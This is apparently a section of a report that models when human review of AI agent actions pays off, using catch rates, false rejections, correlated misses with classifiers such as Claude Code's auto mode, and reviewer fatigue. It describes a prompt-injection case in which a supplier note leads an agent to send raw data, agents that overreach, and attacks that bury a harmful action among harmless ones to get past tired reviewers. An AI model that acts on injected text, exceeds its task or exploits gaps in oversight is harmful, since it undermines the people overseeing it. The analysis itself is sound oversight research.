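So far, the example has assumed that human reviewers make no mistakes. Two numbers describe a reviewer who does make them. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct actions that the reviewer stops. Each false rejection costs the company *B*, the blocking cost.

A review prevents an average loss of *pdL*. It costs *c*, plus *B* whenever the reviewer stops a correct action. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

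*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Solving for *p* gives the review threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *fB*)/(*dL* + *fB*)

If *d* is 1 and *f* is zero, this is *c*/*L* again.

Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, the users' false-rejection rate is at most about 3%. The table uses that rate for supplier payments, with *B* at $20. The two lower catch rates come from experiments in which people approved agents' actions.

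| Catch rate | Threshold | Loss prevented at *p* = 0.5% | Cost of review | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18% | $10.00 | $3.60 | $6.40 |
| 60% | 0.30% | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| 13.6% | 1.3% | $1.36 | $3.60 | −$2.24 |

A reviewer has to catch about 36% of wrong supplier payments to justify checking the average payment. A reviewer who catches 13.6% would stop about two wrong payments a month, but the company would still be about $6,500 a month worse off than with no reviewer. The same reviewer is worth employing to check changes of bank details, where each check prevents an average loss of $13.60.

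The software should also refuse more often when reviewers catch fewer errors. With a perfect reviewer, it should ask about a supplier payment whenever *p* is between 0.15% and 85%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of wrong payments, refusing has a lower expected loss than asking once *p* passes 2%. If the reviewer catches less than about 18%, the software should never ask; it should make payments with *p* below about 1% and refuse the rest.

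### Inspecting a proposal or redoing the work

The formula describes a reviewer who inspects the agent's proposal and accepts or rejects it. Some reviewers instead set the proposal aside and work out the payment from the invoice. If their own error rate is *r*, the expected loss is *c* + *rL*, whatever the agent proposed. Redoing the work is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above *r* + *c*/*L*. This is equivalent to Lonkar's rule, which sets the confidence threshold at 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

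The threshold for a "90% accurate" reviewer can differ greatly between the two models. If the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments and passes 90% of correct ones, the inspection threshold is 0.28%. If the reviewer redoes the payments and gets 10% of them wrong, the threshold is 10.15%. An inspector can let through only mistakes the agent has already made, while someone redoing the work adds new ones. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a 90% reviewer success rate for clinical audits, which is the second kind of accuracy because it doesn't depend on how accurate the agent was.

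Redoing the work is still better when the agent is often wrong. Suppose a reviewer can redo a supplier payment in 15 minutes, at a cost of $10, and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The inspector in this table costs $3, catches 60% of wrong payments and stops 3% of correct ones.

| *p* | Carry out | Inspect | Redo | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1 | $4.00 | $12 | $19.99 | carry out |
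| 0.5% | $10 | $7.60 | $12 | $19.90 | inspect |
| 5% | $100 | $43.57 | $12 | $19.00 | redo |
| 50% | $1,000 | $403.30 | $12 | $10.00 | refuse |

Redoing the task becomes better than inspecting the answer at about 1%, because the mistakes an inspector misses then cost more than the extra 12 minutes that redoing takes. In practice, people mix the two. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, and many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. A company that times its reviewers should find out whether they are inspecting the agent's work or redoing it.

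### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled comparison of human approval with Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

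The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only six that it let through. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. For supplier payments, that decline would raise the review threshold from 1.1% to 3.6%. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who approve without reading reach 50 prompts sooner.

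With this many testers, chance could account for only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and less idea of which ones mattered. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and these commands were meant to be obvious.

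Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The 89% applies to planted commands. In an earlier test by the company, the classifier caught only 83% of the real overreach, and its engineers wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

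Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could find the careful people and assign them to review the supplier payments, but in the second it would have to change how everyone works.

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. The plan rejections show that these users are willing to say no to an agent, which makes it more likely that they approve many commands without reading them. But neither figure gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the requests or plans were wrong.

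The production data on harm is closer to what a company needs. Among the sessions Anthropic had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, though, so if people choose manual approval for their riskiest work, that mode will look worse however well they review. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

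The production gap is also smaller than expected from the experiment. The testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, but serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in the manual sessions. If the two groups of sessions were otherwise alike and auto mode missed 11–17% of harmful actions, the users would have missed 29–45% and caught more than half. That assumption is shaky, but the calculation is a reason not to apply the 13.6% figure directly to people working on their own projects.

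### Catch rates in other experiments

People have caught far more in experiments where wrong actions were common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. Across 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players knew they were looking for threats, so someone who sees one threat in a thousand commands would probably miss a larger share.

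The 60% catch rate comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one part of that study, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the day's tasks required. Participants blocked 59.6% of those and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so *f* was about 6%. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

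An average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of mistake. In the same study, 88% of participants let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Players of the game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of commands that went outside the task, such as reading stored passwords for a cloud account. The threat they missed most often, at 65%, was a command to run a script with an innocent name, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

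Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of attempts to clear out old build files. That is one of the worst cases in the game, but it shows how much *f* can matter. A reviewer who caught 66% of wrong supplier payments and stopped 45% of correct ones would have a threshold of 0.9%, compared with 0.27% if *f* were 3%. Reviewers can easily achieve a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

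People still miss a lot when they have longer to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%) and recognized it but failed to fix it in another four. A reviewer at an approval gate only has to recognize the defect, so the equivalent catch rate is about 45%.

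In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect and misread it. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they left the defect in place, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to *d*.

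### What raises the catch rate

A reviewer can't catch a mistake that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that the user forbade this.

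Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 volunteers per version. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The last column converts the results into a threshold for supplier payments, with *c* at $3 and *B* at $20.

| What the prompt showed | *d* | *f* | Median time | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 0.52% |
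| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 0.44% |
| User's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 0.41% |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 0.38% |

Checking the average supplier payment would lose $0.16 with the short description but save $1.76 with the last version, less about $0.19 for the reviewer's extra 17 seconds. People caught more violations partly because they were more suspicious, since they also stopped more legitimate requests. But overall accuracy also rose, from 68% to 81%. Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence. The further gain from organizing it could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on several linked steps.

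A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second study, people spotted 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process.

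The researchers then linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared this with the log alone. With the checklist, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even when the agent was mistaken.

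Reviewers seem to catch more defects when they are more skilled and spend more time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the comparison overstates what slower checking would achieve.

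Seeing their own mistakes may help reviewers more. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain part of the rise. A visible failure by the agent may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people.

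How thorough a check should be depends on what is at stake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of effort directly, though its reviewers were copies of an AI model checking financial briefs. They caught 32% of planted defects when allowed to look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If a person had the same catch rates and each lookup cost $3, one lookup would save a net $0.20 on the average supplier payment, and three would lose money. For a change of bank details, nine lookups would save a net $73, compared with $29 for one.

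*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills reviewers need. It recommends adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and giving them ways to maintain their expertise. It is a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, so it supports trying these measures but doesn't show how much any of them would raise *d*.

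Sending people fewer prompts, another possible remedy for fatigue, didn't help in the one short test covered here. In the simulated-day study, a model approved eight harmless actions for a second group of 44 people, who decided only the other ten. They blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided all 18. The session lasted only a few minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

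### Planting test cases

The company can measure *d* by planting wrong payments among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Approving a planted payment must not move any money. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which payments are planted.

A rough estimate of the catch rate is often enough. If reviewers stop 18 of 30 planted payments, the true rate is plausibly between 41% and 77%. That whole range is above the 36% needed to justify checking the average payment, and the 30 reviews cost only $90. Telling good reviewers from weak ones takes more cases, because each reviewer needs a few dozen.

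The planted mistakes should resemble the real ones in kind and size. Suppose half of the company's wrong payments are duplicates that cost $500 each, because suppliers usually return the money, and half go to strangers and cost $3,500 each. The average is still $2,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of the duplicates and 30% of the payments to strangers stops 60% of the mistakes but only 37.5% of the loss. The formula should use 37.5%, which barely justifies the check. A test containing only duplicates would give a catch rate of 90%.

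Ordinary work is enough to measure *f*, since most payments are correct. If reviewers stop 95 of the 2,900 payments in a month and 86 of those were correct, *f* is about 3%. Lonkar suggests recording four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct results the reviewer changed, and cases the reviewer passed to someone else. Accepted errors are the hardest to count because they look like any other approval until someone checks them again.

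Planting errors also changes what reviewers see. Adding 30 wrong payments to a month's 2,900 would triple the share that are wrong, from 0.5% to 1.5%. If seeing more errors makes reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate will hold only while the company keeps planting them.

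## When reviewers and automated checks miss the same errors

The company can plant wrong payments to learn what share of them its reviewer catches. But that share is the wrong number to use if an automated check goes first, because the reviewer then adds value only by catching errors the check missed, and those may be the hardest to catch.

Suppose the company runs the $0.20 automated check, which misses 40% of wrong payments, before a reviewer who also misses 40%. If the two checks are independent, 16% of errors (40% of 40%) get past both. Independence means that the reviewer is as likely to catch an error the software missed as one it caught. If the reviewer instead misses exactly the same errors as the software, 40% get past both, the same share as with the software alone.

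### The joint miss rate

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between the misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the share of errors that both checks miss as:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

When *ρ* is zero, this is the product of the two miss rates. If both checks have the same miss rate *m*, the second check's catch rate on errors the first one missed is its usual catch rate times 1 − *ρ*. The second check therefore adds nothing when *ρ* is 1, and the combined miss rate stays at *m*. With *ρ* at 0.5, a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would catch 30% of those the software missed.

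If the miss rates differ, the two checks can't miss exactly the same errors, so *ρ* can't reach 1. The share of errors that both miss can't exceed the smaller of the two rates.

### Overlap in Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic published enough counts from its study of 1,053 testers to work out the overlap between people and auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
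| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If their misses were independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Because six is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%. The range treats the 116 misses as separate cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted, and if a few commands caused most of the misses, the range should be wider.

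With miss rates of 11% and 86%, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.14, so the correlation of about 0.09 here isn't negligible.

An automated check changes two inputs to the rule for reviewing a supplier payment. The error probability *p* falls because the software has already stopped some errors, and the reviewer's catch rate *d* now applies only to the errors that remain. Lowering the catch rate from 13.6% to 5.2% raises the review threshold from 1.3% to 3.5%.

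This difference matters for payments to new suppliers, 4% of which are wrong. After the automated check stops 60% of the errors, about 1.6% of the payments it passes are wrong. Reviewing the payments that pass would save about $240 a month if the reviewer caught 13.6% of the remaining errors, but would lose about $540 a month if the reviewer caught 5.2%. At 11%, the top of the range, review would roughly break even. A reviewer who catches 60% of all errors would still be worth paying for if that rate fell in the same proportion, to 23%.

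### An automated check's miss rate depends on the test

The count of 116 misses also depends on which commands Anthropic planted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had.

| Test set | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
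| Anthropic, synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic, commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

The plausible range for the last figure is 73.8% to 87.4%. Among the actions that auto mode's classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks, and don't regard the two as contradictory.

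These miss rates would lead the company to different decisions. If a check missed 17% of wrong payments to new suppliers, 0.7% of the payments it passed would be wrong. If it missed 81%, 3.3% would be wrong. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate is worth paying for only in the second case. The company therefore has to test the software on the kinds of error that occur in its own payments.

### Why checks miss the same errors

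People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write a program that determines whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Four students had made the same mistake about comparing angles, and some failures were shared by programs from different universities.

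Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this happens. Suppose each input has a difficulty, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen programmer fails on it. The chance that two programmers working separately both fail on that input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail exceeds the square of the average difficulty by the variance in difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

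Payments work the same way. Suppose that in the earlier case, where half of the wrong payments are duplicates and half go to strangers, the software and the reviewer each miss 10% of the duplicates and 70% of the payments to strangers. Each misses 40% of errors overall, but together they miss 25%, not the 16% expected if their misses were independent. Seven out of eight errors that get past the software are payments to strangers, so the reviewer catches only three in eight of them overall. The errors that get past the software also cost more, averaging $3,125 instead of $2,000. The company should therefore re-estimate both *L* and *d* for payments that have passed the software check.

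Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. If the agent wrongly reports in its summary that an invoice matches a purchase order, neither software nor a person reading only that summary can detect the error.

Reviewers may also defer to the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had 20 hours of training in AI. A model's answers can also be swayed by a person's. In another trial the paper cites, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

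Some commands in Anthropic's study likely looked harmless to both the testers and auto mode, which would explain the overlap. Deference probably doesn't explain it, because the testers were approving commands by hand.

### Language models make similar mistakes

A second language model checking the first one's work may miss the same errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for chance agreement. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time, even if their mistakes are unrelated. After the adjustment, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. *Correlated Errors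 in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Later tests with larger panels also found that models' errors overlapped a lot. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

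Using a checking model from a different family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to judge product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If the same correlations applied to two payment checks that each catch 60% of errors, the second would catch 28% of the first one's misses if both came from the same family and 40% if they came from different families.

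Adding more copies of the same check soon stops helping. In a model that Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt from reliability engineering, some misses have a cause that all the checks share, and the rest are independent. Suppose a shared cause makes every check miss the same 20% of errors, and each check independently misses a quarter of the rest. One check then misses 40% of errors, two miss 25%, and three miss about 21%, but the rate never falls below 20% however many are added. One of these checks paired with an unrelated check that also misses 40% would together miss only 16%.

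Overlapping checks can still be useful. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Even so, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very unreliable program accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting is good at removing errors of that kind, but it did little about a geometry mistake that many of the programs shared.

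### Do people and models fail differently?

The best argument for keeping a human check is that people and models have different weaknesses. A tired reviewer may overlook a wrong digit that software would catch, and an experienced accountant would question a fluent but false explanation that a model may pass.

Some recent data support this argument. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of three people with two models, Sonnet and Gemini, on questions about AI safety. The committees answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 65.3%. The published figures imply that the committees correctly answered 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while Gemini, which was about as accurate as the committees overall, correctly answered only 28% of them. The committees therefore added more than a second model of similar accuracy, though much less than their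 overall score would suggest. In medicine, Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 case descriptions in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than two models' errors differed from each other.

But reviewers and automated checks can both fail on the same hard cases. Amoei and colleagues also cite research on screening mammograms, where lesions that were hard for radiologists to diagnose were also hard for AI. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models tended to make errors on the same everyday reasoning problems, so the amount of overlap varies with the task.

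A low correlation between a reviewer's misses and those of the automated checks isn't enough to make the reviewer useful. Someone who approves every payment without reading it misses easy and hard errors alike, so their misses are unrelated to how hard the errors are, but they catch nothing.

To test whether a human check adds value, the company can measure how many of the wrong payments missed by the software are caught by people who haven't seen its verdict. To keep costs down, it can first run 75 planted errors through the software, for $15. About 30 should get through, and the company can mix those into the reviewers' ordinary work for $90. It should then repeat the test with the software's verdict visible, because that may change what people catch.

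Amoei and colleagues propose a different measure, the joint error rate divided by the rate that independence predicts, and suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above a limit such as 1.2. The ratio can mislead because the decision to add a reviewer depends on the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. In the paper's worked example, the ratio is 2.1, but the clinicians still get 80% of the model's wrong cases right. In Anthropic's tester study, the ratio is 1.1, which would pass, even though the testers caught 5% of auto mode's misses.

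### Reducing the overlap

Hiding the software's verdict prevents reviewers from deferring to it. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. An approval gate makes this harder, because a reviewer who sees only payments that the software has passed already knows the verdict. The company can fix this by mixing in the payments that the software blocked, without marking them. For new suppliers, that adds only about seven reviews a month, or $21, and raises the share of errors in the queue from 1.6% to 4%. A reviewer who knows the verdict can still do the separate job of deciding whether a blocked payment was correct.

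Hiding the verdict doesn't help if both checks still rely on the agent's summary. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the original purchase order or a call to the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. Auto mode's classifier is partly independent because it receives neither the agent's explanations nor its tool results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach. But without the tool results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

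A different kind of check can catch errors that careful reading misses. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five short programs, and finding each one depended on knowing a specialist rule. Four AI reviewers examined each program five times without being given the rules. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, while the other three models never did. Automated tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but they had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were.

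For supplier payments, the equivalent is a simple comparison between the account number on the payment and the one on file. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the invoice is, so this check would stop many of the payments to strangers that the model and the reviewer both miss. But it doesn't show whether the goods arrived, and if someone has already put a thief's account number on file, a payment to the thief will pass.

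## Setting thresholds when reviewer attention is limited

Reviewing all 3,000 supplier payments and bank detail changes takes 150 hours a month. If the only person who can approve them has 50 hours, she can review only 1,000, and each review takes time she could have spent on another.

### Ranking by value per minute

A review's net value is the loss it prevents minus its costs other than the reviewer's time. The company should rank reviews by net value per minute of reviewer time and work down the list until the available hours run out. We again assume a perfect reviewer and sort the supplier payments by the error rates the company observed when it calibrated its agent.

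| Action | Number per month | *p* | *pL* | Reviewed in 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | 20 | 14% | $280 | 20 |
| Change of supplier bank details | 100 | 0.2% | $100 | 100 |
| Supplier payment | 180 | 3% | $60 | 180 |
| Supplier payment | 900 | 0.5% | $10 | 700 |
| Supplier payment | 1,800 | 0.1% | $2 | 0 |

These 1,000 reviews prevent $33,400 of the $39,000 at stake. Reviewing the first 1,000 actions to arrive would prevent about $13,000. Choosing the 1,000 with the highest error probability would prevent only $17,040, because 800 refunds would take the place of the bank details and the ordinary payments.

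The last review on the list prevents a loss of $10. A review usually costs $3, of which $2 pays for three minutes of the reviewer's time and $1 covers interruption and delay. Subtracting that $1 from the $10 leaves $9 for her three minutes, so her time is worth $180 an hour. This rate replaces her $40 hourly wage in *c*, which raises the cost of a review to $10 and the review threshold to 0.5% for supplier payments, 0.02% for bank details and 25% for refunds.

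The price of a check depends on how many reviewer hours are available. With 6 to 15 hours, the last action reviewed would be a payment with a 3% error probability, and a check would cost $60. With more than 60 hours, the reviewer would run out of actions worth checking, and *c* would return to $3. The company can also use the price to decide whether to hire for more hours. Another hour of reviews prevents $200 of losses and costs $60, so the company should pay for ten more hours.

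Dividing by minutes matters when some reviews take longer than others. If a reviewer has to phone the supplier to check a change of bank details, the call is still worth making unless it takes more than 33 minutes.

Net value also depends on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from the same point in a task and tried different interventions. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they trained one system to predict failure and another to predict how much an intervention would help. Decisions based on the second fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.51 for the first. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, so the distinction doesn't always matter much.

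### Waiting in a queue

If actions arrive one at a time and need quick answers, the company can't rank a month's actions before choosing which to review. It can instead review any action for which the expected benefit of review exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold when the queue grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes something similar for institutions that review AI output. Extra submissions carry a cost, which the institution adjusts to keep the load within its capacity, like a congestion charge.

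Even with the right price, the reviewer can't be busy for all 50 hours. Requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer with no slack never catches up. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length that average *s* minutes, the average time from request to decision is:

*s*/(1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Each request also delays the ones behind it. Counting everyone's delay, one more request adds:

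*s*/(1 − *u*)²

Suppose each hour of delay costs $1 per payment, and the reviewer's time and the interruption still cost $2.67 per check.

| Share of time busy | Time to a decision | Total delay from one more request | *c* | Threshold for supplier payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 min | 12 min | $2.87 | 0.14% |
| 80% | 15 min | 75 min | $3.92 | 0.20% |
| 90% | 30 min | 5 hours | $7.67 | 0.38% |
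| 95% | 60 min | 20 hours | $22.67 | 1.1% |

A payment with a 0.5% error probability is worth reviewing until the reviewer is about 92% busy, so the company should plan about 920 reviews a month instead of 1,000. If every review took exactly three minutes, waits before a review would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply near full use. Two reviewers who are each 90% busy give an answer in about 16 minutes if they share one queue, compared with 30 if each has their own.

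*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, uses a queueing model with several reviewers. It requires the software to refuse any action that nobody can review while it is still reversible. If blocking a correct payment costs $20, this is the wrong default for the average supplier payment, because refusing costs $19.90 on average and paying unchecked costs $10. Refusing is better for changes to bank details, where going ahead unchecked costs $100 on average, provided that blocking a correct change costs less than that.

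Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that share one person and can either ask a question or search old records for the answer. Suppose two agents have finished all their other work and only the person can help. If a period of delay costs *w*₁ for one task and *w*₂ for the other, and the person is available in a share *a* of periods, sharing the person adds an expected cost of:

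min(*w*₁, *w*₂)/*a*

The less urgent task waits an average of 1/*a* periods for its turn. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, the extra cost is 2.

Agents ask too often when they ignore the cost their questions impose on other agents. In a test with real language models, a search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success, so an agent counting only its own costs did better to ask. When the person was seldom available, a policy that included the cost to other agents asked 3.0 questions per batch of four tasks instead of 4.0 and lowered total cost by 11% on average. The 11% figure is uncertain because the test had only ten batches. In larger simulations, the saving grew from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48.

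Wang and colleagues also prove that no score based on each task alone always identifies the right question to answer first. Adding a third task can reverse the best order of the other two, because an agent that might find its own answer can wait while others go first. In their example, the wrong order is only about 4% worse, so a simple ranking is still a reasonable starting point.

### When more reviews lower the catch rate

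Reviewers may also check each action less carefully when they have more to review. Direct evidence for this is thin. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, still lists it as a hypothesis to test. Anthropic's testers did catch less as a session went on, but part of that decline may be due to people who didn't read the prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would follow if it were true. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, choosing mostly hard cases: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and every action above a cut-off went to a person. Turan set these costs:

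| Label | Carry out | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these losses, the basic rule sets the threshold at 2% if an action is either safe or one to block, and at about 17% if it is either safe or in need of approval. The risk scores separated the actions so poorly that the cut-off with the lowest loss sent almost every action to a person.

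That result assumes the reviewer never tires. Turan then assumes a reviewer whose catch rate is 100% for the first *C* reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The table counts an action as dangerous if it needed approval or blocking.

| *C* | Best share to send to a person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the person reviews everything |
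|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending about two thirds, because the reviewer's fatigue lets through more than the extra reviews catch. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and the curve doesn't account for recovery. With *C* at 25, five fresh reviewers who took 25 actions each would catch everything, so the model supports hiring more reviewers or giving them breaks as much as it supports reviewing fewer actions.

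Turan also reports that three simulated reviewers, all played by one language model, agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. This shows that the labels depend on the reviewer's attitude to risk, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree.

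An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with *C* at 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the software sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer. With software that sent only 26%, the attack did not begin to succeed until after about 100 harmless actions.

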